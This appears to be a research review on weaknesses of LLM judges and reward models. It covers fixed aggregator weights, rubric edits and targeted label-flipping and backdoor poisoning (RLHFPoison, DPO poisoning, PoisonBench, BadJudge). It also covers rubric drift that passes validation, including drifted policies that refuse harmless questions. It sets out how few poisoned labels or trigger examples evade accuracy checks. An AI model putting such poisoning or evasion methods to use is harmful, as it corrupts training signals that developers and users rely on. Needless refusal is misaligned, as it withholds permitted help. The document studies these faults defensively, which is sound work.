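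Ordinary technical failures can have a similar effect. Acharya and colleagues tested 13 language models as judges and found some replies too badly formatted for software to read the scores. The average failure rate was 0.6% on one dataset and 3.4% on another, but the smallest model failed on 33% of the multilingual samples. Software often records such a failure as a zero, the score the harmlessness rubric reserves for the most severe violations. If 3.4% of answers got a zero by accident and 0.5% deserved one, 87% of the zeros would be accidents, and the aggregator would learn not to treat a zero as a sign of a severe violation.

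Even without such failures, a judge may apply different standards from case to case. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the strongest judges it tested, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Having the judge write its own rubric first reduced contradictions between its two verdicts on the same pair by 16.1%.

### A rubric that changes after training

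The remaining case begins with two sound judges and an aggregator that has correctly learned to predict $1.5A + B$. Someone then edits the safety rubric, and the judge gives the dangerous answer a 3.5 instead of a 0.5. The aggregator's weights are fixed, so the overall score rises by

$$1.5 \times (3.5 - 0.5) = 4.5 \text{ points},$$

from 4.75 to 9.25. The dangerous answer now beats the safe one, which stays at 7.25.

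The damage is proportional to the judge's weight, so the judge that was most reliable during training can do the most harm afterwards. In a plain average of ten judges, rescaled to 0–10, the same edit would add only 0.75 points. A learned aggregator can therefore be safer than a plain average when a judge is bad from the start, but more dangerous when a good judge becomes bad after training.

Repairing a judge can cause the same problem. If the aggregator learned a weight of −1.5 for a reversed safety judge, and someone then corrects the judge's rubric without retraining the aggregator, the aggregator will score the dangerous answer 9.25 and the safe one 2.75. Acharya and colleagues note that calibration assumes a "stationary, recoverable bias", meaning one that stays the same and that labelled data can reveal. A reversed safety judge meets that condition until someone edits its rubric, which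 changes the bias.

Faustino points out that any change to the set of judges requires retraining the aggregator. The same should apply to a change in a rubric, but a developer may not realize this because an edited rubric can still pass benchmark tests. A simple precaution is to keep a fixed set of answers, including dangerous ones, and have every judge rescore them after each edit or model update.

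### What the learned curves can reveal

Faustino's team examined their July aggregator using partial dependence, which measures how the prediction changes, on average, as one judge's score changes. For judge $j$ it is

$$PD_j(x_j) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{-j}}\big[f(x_j, x_{-j})\big],$$

where $x_j$ is that judge's score and $x_{-j}$ stands for all the other scores. To calculate it for harmlessness, one sets the harmlessness score of every answer to 1, leaves the other nine scores as they were and averages the predictions. Repeating this for 2, 3 and so on traces out a curve. In a GAM, the result is simply that judge's own curve plus a constant.

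A downward slope can expose a judge that reverses safety, but the method works less well for the other faults:

- A judge that gives every answer the same score leaves no slope to learn.
- A judge that fails on a fifth of questions has a rising curve, only less steep than it should be. Without a sound version for comparison, a developer would have no reason to suspect it.
- A rubric edit after training leaves a GAM's curves exactly as they were, because the aggregator itself has not changed.

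A downward slope doesn't prove that a rubric is bad either. Suppose a safety judge also rewards length, so its score is $s + v$, where $s$ is safety and $v$ is length, while another judge measures only $v$. If the raters care only about safety, the best prediction of their ratings is the first score minus the second, so the length judge gets a negative weight even though it measures length perfectly.

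### Why the harmlessness judge counted for little

The July curves showed a problem that nobody had introduced deliberately. Predictions rose steadily with the scores for relevance, reasoning, conciseness and style, but the curves for harmlessness, privacy and bias were flat or went up and down. The aggregator gave little weight to safety even though its judges had sound rubrics.

Sprejer and colleagues found much the same in the October paper, using a different measure. They calculated each judge's importance as one minus the p-value of its curve, so a judge scores high when chance alone would rarely produce such a curve. They trained the GAM 20 times with slightly different settings. Truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency ranked highest, while honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth ranked lowest. They call this concerning for safety-critical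 uses.

Because this measure uses p-values, it reflects the strength of the evidence for an effect rather than its size. A small effect can score close to 1 if there is enough data, and a large one can score low if few answers reveal it, as may have happened with harmlessness. The 20 runs varied the model's settings, so their agreement doesn't guarantee the same ranking on a new sample of answers.

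The raters may be one reason for the low weight. Of the 14 character descriptions, only the parent's mentions safety, though the privacy advocate, the ethicist and the lawyer have related concerns. If these four gave safety a weight of 1.5 and the other ten gave it none, the aggregator would learn a weight of about 0.43. Raters may also dislike refusals, which can score well on harmlessness, and this could make the curve go up and down.

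Overlap between judges can also make their weights misleading. If two judges always give the same score, an aggregator can give one a weight of 1.5 and the other zero, or each 0.75, and its predictions will be identical. Each judge can then look unimportant even though the pair matters a great deal. Acharya and colleagues found correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the scores of different language models using the same rubric. Some of this agreement reflects real quality, but *CARE* (2026) attributes some of judges' correlated errors to shared hidden influences, such as a bias toward long or formal answers.

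The third possibility is a bad rubric, since a judge that ignores safety can also have a flat curve. The harmlessness rubric that Sprejer and colleagues used is mostly sensible, but it also deducts points for awkward refusals and excessive apologies, so its score partly measures style.

Collecting more scores from the same judges may not reveal which influence on the scores is quality. Shin and Sala (2026) prove this in *VoirDire* for a simple model in which judges respond to two independent influences, quality and a nuisance such as length. Suppose the sum of two judges' scores tracks quality and their difference tracks length. If the two influences are equally strong and normally distributed, the scores would have the same distribution if the sum tracked length and the difference tracked quality, however many answers the judges score. Ratings can distinguish the two influences, but only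 by treating whatever the raters reward as quality.

Shin and Sala get around this by changing the formatting, length or order of presentation of answers while trying to keep the quality the same. The same judges score both versions, and the combinations of scores that changed most between versions are then given less influence. Across 12 datasets, this cut the average error by up to 26.8% and raised accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points compared with existing ways of combining judges.

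A developer could reverse this method to test a harmlessness judge, using pairs of answers that differ only in safety. If the judge gives both versions the same score, the judge or its rubric is at fault. If the judge scores the unsafe version lower but the overall score hardly changes, the raters probably cared little about safety or saw too few unsafe answers. If the overall score falls because other judges also score the unsafe version lower, their overlap with the harmlessness judge explains its low weight. The test would miss a judge that fails only on certain topics unless the developer included those topics.

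## How a small share of targeted labels changes a reward model or a trained judge

Randomly flipping labels does little harm until many are flipped. In *Aligning to Illusions*, it took random flips in 16.3% of labels to halve the average score gap between better and worse answers for a reward model with 86 million parameters, and 32.6% for one with 2 billion. Someone who chooses which labels to change needs to change far fewer. In one experiment, changing 0.3% of labels was enough to raise the answer a reward model had scored lowest above the others.

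### Why chosen labels do more than random ones

The rater who swapped scores only on medicine doses did outsized damage by changing about 1% of the labels. An attacker can do the same with any feature or outcome that has few correct labels.

Suppose that mentioning a certain brand adds $w$ to an answer's score. Take the comparisons in which one answer mentions the brand, the other does not, and the two are otherwise equally good. If $m$ labels favour the brand and $n$ go against it, these comparisons contribute

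$$-m\log\sigma(w) - n\log\sigma(-w)$$

to the Bradley-Terry loss, which is smallest at $w = \log(m/n)$. In a clean dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 200 might involve the brand and split evenly, so $w = 0$. If an attacker flips 90 of the 100 labels that go against the brand, the split becomes 190 to 10. Then $w$ rises to 2.94, and the model prefers the brand 95% of the time. The attacker has changed 0.09% of the dataset. Ninety random flips would probably miss these 200 comparisons altogether.

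If no clean label goes against the feature, $n = 0$ and the loss keeps falling as $w$ grows. Only the length of training or a penalty on large weights limits $w$. A backdoor exploits this by using a trigger that ordinary data almost never contain. The contamination rate may be 0.5% overall but close to 100% among inputs with the trigger. The attacker therefore needs enough examples for the model to learn the trigger, rather than a large share of the dataset. But planting a backdoor usually requires more access than flipping labels, because the attacker must also get the trigger into the text.

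Average accuracy is a poor way to detect either kind of attack, as R² was for the medicine doses. If 0.5% of test inputs contain the targeted feature and accuracy on them falls from 90% to zero, the average drops by only 0.45 points, provided the fault does not spread to other inputs. If a trigger never appears in the test set, the average does not change.

### Early attacks on reward models

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) simulated an annotator who can change labels but not text. The annotator wants the final model to write longer answers, which cost users more when providers charge by length. The researchers flipped 5% of the labels in a set of safety comparisons, trained a LLaMA-7B reward model, and then trained a policy against it.

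With clean labels, the reward model preferred the longer answer in 41.5% of test pairs. That share rose to 46.1% when the researchers flipped labels at random among comparisons that suited the annotator's aim, and to 50.2% when they chose the flips more carefully. The chosen flips made up 5% of all labels, and the paper seems to intend the same for the random flips. If so, the random flips raised the share by about one percentage point for each 1% of labels flipped, and the chosen flips raised it by nearly two. The policy wrote a longer answer than the clean policy on 73.1% of prompts after chosen flips and on 57.1% after random ones.

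With the chosen flips, the reward model's accuracy at recognizing the safer answer fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%. With the random flips, accuracy fell by less than a tenth of a point, yet the policy's share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 13.7%. A developer who checked only the reward model's accuracy would have missed both the longer answers and the extra harm.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, gave the attacker the narrower aim of making the reward model score one particular answer above others. They targeted the answer that a clean reward model rated lowest. The attacker could see the dataset and flip labels but not edit the answers. On a safety dataset of about 30,000 examples, again with a LLaMA-7B reward model, flipping 0.3% of labels (about 90) was enough for the attack to succeed completely. The same number of flips also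 pushed the best-rated answer to the bottom. Test accuracy hardly changed, and the researchers point out that even a ten-point drop might not look suspicious, because people disagree about preferences.

A policy trained against such a reward model also learned to give the target answer. It did so 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped and 99% with 5% flipped, compared with less than 1% without an attack.

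The 0.3% figure is an extreme case, and it comes from a single run, because the experiment was expensive. Wu and colleagues also explain that the safety dataset contains many identical answers, so a few flips can cover most of the evidence about the target. In other settings the attacks needed more:

- For product recommendations, full success took 5% of labels with a neural network and 10% with a linear model.
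- In two of three simulated robot tasks, success was only just over 50% with 10% of labels flipped.

None of the three defences tested on the safety dataset had a significant effect. One removes unusual data, one removes the labels that the model fits worst, and one limits how much the model can learn from any single label. The third did help in some of the other settings. Removing badly fitted labels may fail because 90 labels that agree with one another are easy to fit.

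### How few labels it takes to poison DPO

DPO, which skips the reward model, may be even easier to poison. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, give harmful answers. Their attacker could edit prompts and labels, and could first train a clean copy of the model to find which labels mattered most. They conclude that poisoning the most influential 0.5% of the data, about 212 comparisons, works about as well as poisoning a random 4% to 5%.

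Their results for Llama 2 support this only in part. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the model's harmfulness at 3.42 out of 5 when a chosen 0.5% of the labels were poisoned and 3.43 when a random 4% were. After two passes, however, the chosen 0.5% gave a rating of 2.09, barely above the 1.99 from a random 0.5%. Longer training strengthened the backdoor, as one would expect when few clean labels counteract it. A second measure of harm, based on a clean reward model, was 2.46 for the chosen 0.5% after five passes, compared with 3.02 for a random 4% and 4.26 for a random 5%.

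The trigger made a large difference. Without one, an attacker needed to flip a chosen 25% of labels to match the effect of flipping a random 50%. The most damaging labels also differed between models, and those for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two. An annotator who doesn't know which model the developer will train would therefore find it harder to choose which labels to flip.

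It is unclear whether DPO is more fragile than training with a reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues compare their 0.5% with a figure of about 4% from earlier work on reward models, which used a different method of attack. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, derive bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must add to impose a chosen policy. Their results suggest that when the attacker's target is far from the starting model, DPO tends to stay closer to the starting model than the reward-model method does. But their analysis assumes simple linear models and an attacker who can write whatever comparisons are needed.

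### PoisonBench: 22 models under the same attacks

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) built *PoisonBench* to compare how different models respond to the same backdoors. The attacker can edit prompts, answers and labels in a small share of the preference data, but cannot change the earlier stages of training. In four of the eight scenarios, the attacker poisons 3% of Anthropic's comparisons to make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. In the other four, the attacker poisons 5% of UltraFeedback to make answers less helpful, truthful, honest or faithful to instructions. The main experiments use DPO, so they measure damage to policies and provide only indirect evidence about reward models and judges.

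When the trigger was present, the average rise in mentions across the four subjects varied by model, from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B. The attacks on helpfulness lowered helpfulness by 21% to 58%, while those on honesty never lowered honesty by more than 12%. Without the trigger, most models' behaviour changed by less than 2%.

Larger models were not reliably more resistant to poisoning. In the Qwen-2.5 family, mentions rose by an average of 8 points in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 78 points in the 14-billion-parameter model. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model resisted slightly better. The ICML 2025 version of *PoisonBench*, which covers 22 models, concludes that size does not always help and that its effect depends on the model family.

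Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share $r$ from 0.01% to 5% and found a roughly log-linear relation with the frequency $f$ of the unwanted mention. For Tesla and Llama-3-8B, it is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41.$$

Each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The formula gives 0.06% with no poisoned data, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. For this model and subject, it implies that the effect stays small at first and then rises very fast, whereas Fu and colleagues infer that even a tiny amount of poisoned data can greatly alter a model. A developer who tested 1% and saw almost nothing could badly underestimate the effect of 5%.

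The fits are also rough. For Qwen-1.5-14B, the formula predicts that about 6% of answers will mention Tesla at a poisoned share of 3%, but the main experiment found a rise of 65 percentage points. The relation cannot hold much beyond a poisoned share of 5%, because the predicted frequency would exceed 100%.

Training methods designed for noisy labels gave little protection. Attacks on helpfulness and harmlessness lowered those qualities by an average of 28.6% with rDPO, compared with 30.0% with ordinary DPO. This makes sense because rDPO corrects for random flips, while a backdoor concentrates the flips on examples that contain the trigger. IPO was the most resistant method, with an average drop of 22.7%. But the helpfulness of the model trained with IPO changed by 21% even without the trigger, compared with 12% for DPO.

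### BadJudge: backdoors in fine-tuned judges

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked judges in *BADJUDGE*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to score answers from 1 to 5, using 100,000 examples from Feedback-Collection, a dataset that pairs answers with rubrics, written feedback and scores. The attack also needs a second model, controlled by the attacker, which they trained to put the trigger in every answer. In the main tests, they poisoned 10% of the judge's training data and had the judge score the second model's answers to 80 prompts.

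The paper distinguishes three levels of access:

- With minimal access, the attacker can supply text, for example by posting it on websites that a developer may collect, but cannot score it or decide which examples enter the dataset.
- With partial access, the attacker supplies both text and scores, as a malicious annotator might, but still cannot choose the examples.
- With full access, the attacker controls the text, the scores and the choice of examples, like someone who trains a judge and then publishes it for others to download.

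The table shows the range of results across three kinds of trigger. Agreement is the share of ordinary answers that the judge and GPT-4o-mini gave exactly the same score. It was 42.5% before poisoning.

| Access | Change in the attacker's average score | Attacker's answers scored 5 | Agreement on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | −0.3 to +1.0 | 0% to 1% | 48% to 55% |
| Partial | +0.3 to +2.3 | 10% to 85% | 24% to 46% |
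| Full | +2.2 to +3.4 | 63% to 94% | 25% to 45% |

In the strongest case, which required full access, the average score rose from 1.5 to 4.9, although GPT-4o-mini scored the same answers at only about 1.6. The paper's abstract also reports a 20% score inflation under minimal access, but that figure comes from a single trigger, and scores fell slightly with the other two.

Agreement on ordinary answers fell by 2.6 points on average, but in some cases by 17 to 19 points, so not every backdoor was well hidden. Each percentage comes from 80 prompts and has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so small differences mean little. The main results look more like single runs than the three-run averages the paper describes, because every percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 80 prompts.

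The paper's main text and appendix give different results for poisoning 1% of the data with full access. In the main text, the average score rises from 1.4 to 4.6, and the judge gives 81.2% of the attacker's answers the top score. In the appendix, which is presented as the full figures for the same experiment, the average rises from 2.03 to 4.54, and 76.3% of answers get the top score. Both versions show a strong attack, but the main text describes a drop in agreement of about 5 points, while in the appendix agreement halves, from 45.0% to 22.5%. A developer who measured agreement would probably notice a drop that large.

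Tong and colleagues also tested judges that choose the better of two answers. With full access and 10% poisoning, one trigger raised the attacker's win rate from 22.5% to 95%, but the other two lowered it to 10% or less. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from nearly 80% to 54% or less, which would be easy to notice.

Two specialized judges gave better examples of a hidden fault. One is a safety filter with about a billion parameters that labels prompts as toxic or safe. The abstract reports that the backdoor made it pass toxic prompts 89% of the time, but the body gives 83.9% in one place and 82.9% in another. The results table gives 82.87%, up from 45.03% before poisoning, an increase of about 38 points. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 92.7%. The paper counts every appearance of the desired verdict as a success, even when that verdict is correct, which might explain the high rate before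 poisoning.

The other specialized judge ranks documents for a search system. After the researchers poisoned 10% of its 200,000 training passages, the judge put the attacker's document first for 96.9% of 6,980 test queries, compared with 0.7% without poisoning.

An attacker can put the trigger in the user's instruction or the rubric instead of the answer. When the attacker had full access, the scoring judge gave the top score 60% of the time with the trigger in the instruction and 67.5% of the time with it in the rubric. Reviewing only the answers in a training set would therefore miss some poisoned examples.

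### Detecting the backdoor and merging it away

Tong and colleagues tried three ways of detecting poisoned inputs to the scoring judge. One looks for words that make the text improbable. It flagged 79% to 94% of inputs with a trigger, but also more than 80% of those without one. Another looks for unusual activity inside the model, and it detected nothing for two of the three triggers.

The third method uses another language model to check whether the judge's written reasons contradict its score. It flagged clean inputs more often than poisoned ones. This may be because the examples in the prompt present matching reasons and scores as contradictions, so the idea is worth retesting with corrected examples.

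Attempts to remove the backdoor went better. Further training on clean data cut the share of top scores from 93.8% to 6.3%, though the average score was still 2.79, well above the original 1.51. Merging, which combines two models by averaging their weights, cut the share to zero and the average score to 1.62. It also raised agreement on ordinary answers from 45.0% to 53.8%.

Merging requires two models trained from the same base. If each judge's training adds a useful change $u$ and a fault $f$ to the base weights $\theta_0$, the merged judge has weights

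$$\frac{\theta_A+\theta_B}{2} = \theta_0 + \frac{u_A+u_B}{2} + \frac{f_A+f_B}{2}.$$

Merging two judges averages their weights. If only one judge has a backdoor, or if the two backdoors change the weights in unrelated ways, merging halves each backdoor's changes and may leave it too weak to work. If both judges have the same backdoor, merging preserves it in full. Tong and colleagues merged a poisoned scoring judge with a poisoned comparing judge. One backdoor raised a score and the other picked a winner, and this difference may be why averaging disrupted them.

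Merging reduces the attack's success to nearly zero, as the abstract claims, but only for scoring. When the merged model compared pairs, the attacker's answer still won 58.8% of the time, down from 95%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs was 56.2%, down from the original 78.8%. Merging takes little compute and seems worth trying, but it doesn't guarantee a clean judge.

### Small models and missing repeats

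The models attacked in these studies have at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models now in use. *PoisonBench* gives some reason to expect larger models to be vulnerable too, but the thresholds may differ. Several groups have since found that a small share of targeted labels can cause a large fault that ordinary tests largely miss. The individual numbers are less well supported, because the 0.3% result came from one run, which *SAFER* (2025) does not mention when citing it, and I know of no independent repeat of the BadJudge experiments.

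*SAFER* also observes that most studies demonstrate attacks rather than ways to detect them or repair the damage. Defences are often tested under easier conditions than a real attack. *TPO* (2026), for example, tests a robust training method on a model with half a billion parameters, using random and targeted flips of 10% to 40% of the labels. It tunes each method on validation labels known to be clean, which a developer facing a real attack may not have.

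### What a provable bound guarantees

Experiments can show that an attack works, but they can't rule out a better one. Some researchers therefore try to prove limits that hold for every possible attack. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, bound the number of flips needed to give a reward model a particular set of scores. They assume that the model computes its score as a weighted sum of fixed features. Training then responds only to the part of a label change that those features can express. If $d_i$ is that part for comparison $i$, the attacker needs at least

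$$\frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{\max_i |d_i|}$$

flips. If the attack requires a shift of 0.01 in each of 10,000 comparisons, the minimum is $1/0.01 = 100$ flips. A developer who knows that untrusted annotators supplied fewer than 100 labels can then rule out that attack. The upper bound is less comforting, because the number of flips needed can be much smaller than in a naive attack when the model has few features relative to the number of comparisons. The theory also lets label probabilities change by fractions, so it only approximates real flips.

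*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for attackers who alter the reward signal directly. In the linear settings it studies, an attacker can easily impose some target policies, while the structure of the task makes others resistant to poisoning.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, offer a broader guarantee, called a certificate of robustness. They consider a model that learns from a stream of data, in which each example comes from an attacker with probability $\varepsilon$. The attacker can watch the model learn and adapt. If $\theta_t$ is the model after $t$ updates and $\ell$ measures its loss, the certificate is a number $c(\varepsilon)$ such that

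$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\theta_t)\right] \le c(\varepsilon)$$

whatever the attacker does within the allowed range of inputs. The actual damage may be much smaller, since $c(\varepsilon)$ is only an upper limit. Bose and colleagues applied the method to reward learning on HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, but with a linear model on top of features from BERT, an older language model. They leave deep networks to future work.

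Such a certificate can also miss a targeted fault if $\ell$ is an average over ordinary inputs, as in their image experiments. A developer can instead measure the loss on a narrower set of inputs, such as questions about medicine doses, but has to know which inputs to choose. The developer doesn't know a backdoor's trigger, and so doesn't know which inputs would reveal it.

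## Rubric changes that pass validation but shift a judge's preferences

Anyone who can edit a judge's prompt can change its rubric, whereas planting a backdoor requires access to the judge's training data. Developers routinely revise rubrics to fix mistakes or remove ambiguity, and they usually check a revision by measuring how often the judge agrees with known labels on a benchmark. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a harmful revision can pass this check. The altered rubrics kept a judge's benchmark accuracy about the same or raised it slightly, but moved its choices away from human preferences on another kind of data. In the worst case, accuracy on that data fell from 82.6% to 54.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

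They call this rubric-induced preference drift. The definition involves a benchmark $D_{\text{bench}}$, on which the developer can check the judge, and a target $D_{\text{target}}$, on which the developer will use the judge without being able to check it. Let $A(R, D)$ be the share of answer pairs in $D$ for which the judge, using rubric $R$, picks the answer that the reference labels favour. Replacing $R$ with $R'$ causes drift if both of these conditions hold:

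$$A(R', D_{\text{bench}}) \ge A(R, D_{\text{bench}}) - \epsilon,$$

$$A(R', D_{\text{target}}) < A(R, D_{\text{target}}) - \tau.$$

Under this definition, a rubric change reduces benchmark accuracy by no more than a small tolerance $\epsilon$ but reduces target accuracy by more than a margin $\tau$. The judge model, questions and answers stay the same. The change does not have to be intentional.

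### Four benchmarks and four targets

The experiment used five preference datasets to make four benchmark-target pairs, two for helpfulness and two for harmlessness. Ding and colleagues treat each dataset's labels as human preferences, although GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels. The person or program editing the rubric could not change the judge or the answers, but had 2,000 labelled pairs from both the benchmark and the target, samples the paper calls small. The final test used another 1,000 pairs from each.

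The table gives the accuracy of the main judge, Qwen3-14B, with the original rubric and then with the altered one.

| Benchmark | Target | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena, real-world questions | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena, creative writing | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RMB, harmlessness | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% |
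| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% |

On both harmlessness pairs, a developer looking only at the benchmark would have seen an improvement.

Ding and colleagues then gave the same rubrics to two other judges, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3. Target accuracy fell for both judges on all four pairs, by 2.1 to 21.7 points. With 1,000 test pairs, a fall of two or three points could be chance, but the falls on RMB were too large for that, with Gemma dropping from 82.2% to 60.5% and DeepSeek from 73.1% to 54.3%.

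They also repeated the experiment with rubrics made using a different judge, Gemma-3-12B, and describe the effect on harmlessness as weaker and more mixed. It looks that way partly because they measure the effect by the gap between benchmark and target accuracy. On RMB, the judges began with higher accuracy on the target than on the benchmark, so a fall on the target narrowed the gap. Target accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset pair, but for DeepSeek on RMB it fell by only 4.2 points, compared with 18.8 for the rubric made using Qwen.

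### What the altered rubrics reward

The altered rubrics contain no obviously bad instructions. In the one for real-world questions, the judge is told to treat unrequested information as a flaw and to choose the shorter answer in a tie. In one example, a user asks which service to restart on a laptop and wants a short reply. The judge prefers an answer that suggests several fixes when it uses the original rubric, but an answer that names only one service when it uses the altered rubric.

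For harmlessness, the altered rubrics favour saying as little as possible. The RMB version ranks a bare refusal of a harmful request above one that explains why the request is wrong. This preference can extend to harmless questions. When a user asks "Do you cheat when playing games?", the reference label favours an answer that says no and explains that cheating is unfair. A judge using the altered rubric from the HH-RLHF pair chooses the answer that only says no.

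Ding and colleagues describe such edits as preserving the original criteria. The edits mostly keep the broad headings but change the weight on each, so a judge that follows its instructions well should change its verdicts. This would also explain why the drift carries over to other judges. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics for grading reports on the security of cloud computing systems. With the same judge and reports, changing the rubric's content moved the share of correct reports that passed from 2% to 100%. Switching the judge among three Claude models usually moved that share by only a few points.

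### Why reading the rubric may not help

Another safeguard is to have someone read the new rubric before using it. Ding and colleagues tested a version of this by asking a language model to compare each altered rubric with the original, without telling it which was which. The model preferred the altered rubric in all 30 comparisons for each of the four pairs.

This is a warning against relying on a language model to review rubrics, but it is weaker evidence about human reviewers. The 30 comparisons used the same two texts each time, so they show that the evaluator was consistent, not that 30 reviewers agreed. The evaluator's instructions also favoured the altered rubrics. For harmlessness, they preferred rubrics that penalize any compliance with harmful prompts, and for helpfulness, they warned against a bias toward verbosity. A rubric that rewards refusals or short answers should do well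 by those standards.

Ding and colleagues conclude that poor rubric quality did not cause the drift. It seems safer to conclude only that a rubric can look better to a reviewer and still produce worse choices on a particular kind of question. Whether "be concise" is good advice depends on what people are asking, which a reviewer can't learn from the rubric alone. An audit therefore also has to examine the verdicts the rubric produces.

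### From the judge's labels to a trained policy

To test whether the drift would carry over to a trained model, Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 answer pairs from each dataset twice, once with the original rubric and once with the altered one. They trained policies on each set of labels with DPO. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the policies' answers on 1,000 new prompts.

When training and testing both used target data, the policy trained on the altered rubric's labels beat the policy trained on the original rubric's labels in 40.2% of comparisons on real-world questions and 41.7% on PKU-SafeRLHF. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference, and the standard error is about 1.6 points. DeepSeek-V3 judged these comparisons, but it was not fully independent because Ding and colleagues had also used it to rewrite the rubrics. Two separate reward models gave similar results, with win rates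 typically around 40%.

Needless refusals probably account for part of the loss on harmlessness, because DeepSeek's instructions put following the user's request first when a question is harmless. In the paper's example, the policy refuses to say which physical characteristics people find attractive in a partner. The harmlessness result does not mean that the policy became more willing to help with dangerous requests.

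The damage also reached the benchmark data, on which the judge with the altered rubric had passed validation. Policies trained only on benchmark pairs won 43.1% of comparisons on UltraFeedback and 33.7% on HH-RLHF. Policies trained on both benchmark and target pairs won 39.7% on UltraFeedback and 23.9% on HH-RLHF, the lowest win rate in the experiment.

According to Ding and colleagues, this happens because validation uses a fixed set of answers, while training leads the policy to write new ones. A judge can also be about equally accurate under two rubrics but make different mistakes. On HH-RLHF, the judge was wrong on 32.6% of pairs with the original rubric and on 30.9% with the altered one. If none of those mistakes overlapped, the two sets of labels would disagree on 63.5% of pairs. The paper does not report the actual overlap. A developer could measure it without human labels by running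 the judge with both rubrics on the same answers.

Correcting the rubric afterwards would not by itself repair the policy, but further training on corrected labels might. Ding and colleagues did not test this.

### Three attempts to limit the drift

Ding and colleagues tested three common ways of making a judge more reliable:

- They added two or four examples of correct judgments to the prompt, none of them from the target data.
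- They took a majority vote of Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, all using the altered rubric.
- They required the altered rubric to pass a second benchmark, which was SHP for helpfulness and the safety part of RewardBench for harmlessness.

The table shows how many points of target accuracy were still missing, compared with Qwen using the original rubric.

| Target | No mitigation | Four examples | Three-judge vote | Second benchmark |
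|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 4.6 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Examples helped in some cases and hurt in others. Giving Gemma two examples lowered its accuracy on real-world questions from 58.3% to 51.2%. Voting recovered at most 3.7 points, because judges that share a rubric also share many of its errors.

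Checking rubrics on a second benchmark reduced the loss by a third or more on three targets but did not reduce it on RMB. The rubric that caused the 27.9-point loss raised Qwen's accuracy on the second benchmark from 86.9% to 89.2%, so it passed both checks. DeepSeek's result was even more misleading, because its accuracy rose from 80.0% to 91.9% on the second benchmark while falling from 73.1% to 54.1% on RMB.

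This test may also make the second benchmark look more effective than it is. Ding and colleagues applied it to rubrics they had already made, but an attacker who knew about both benchmarks could have written a rubric to pass both. Adding more benchmarks can't give a complete guarantee either. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, for any fixed and finite list of criteria, there is some true standard that is uncorrelated with the rubric's scores. That proof concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often a sensible rubric fails.

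### How much drift arises by accident

Drift this large required target labels as well as benchmark data. When Ding and colleagues edited the rubric using only benchmark data, Qwen's accuracy on RMB rose from 82.6% to 85.0%, so fitting a rubric closely to one benchmark does not always make it worse elsewhere.

They also tried up to 30 random rewordings for each pair and kept the one with the lowest target accuracy among those that passed the benchmark. The selected rewordings lowered Qwen's target accuracy by 2.1 to 4.7 points across the four pairs. They take the strong effect of one such rubric as evidence that drift can arise without an adversarial aim, but the selection could explain that effect. The lowest of 30 normally distributed values averages about two standard deviations below the mean, so if random rewording had no average effect but changed accuracy with a standard deviation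 of 2.3 points, selection alone could produce the 4.7-point fall. With the other two judges, the selected rewordings raised target accuracy in three of eight cases. An ordinary edit not selected for harm would probably do less damage.

Small changes in wording can still alter individual verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote a safety policy in ways that three annotators confirmed had the same meaning. To exclude changes that would have happened anyway, they measured

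$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{jitter}},$$

where $P_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of verdicts that differ after the rewrite and $P_{\text{jitter}}$ is the share that differ when the same prompt runs again. The excess reached 9.1% among four small judges, and between 18% and 43% of the flips were on clear-cut cases. A larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess, so this problem may shrink as judges improve. Flips in opposite directions can also cancel, which would leave accuracy almost unchanged.

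Making the policy more lenient had a much larger effect, flipping between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction. Better judges won't solve that problem, because a judge that applies the changed policy is following its instructions.

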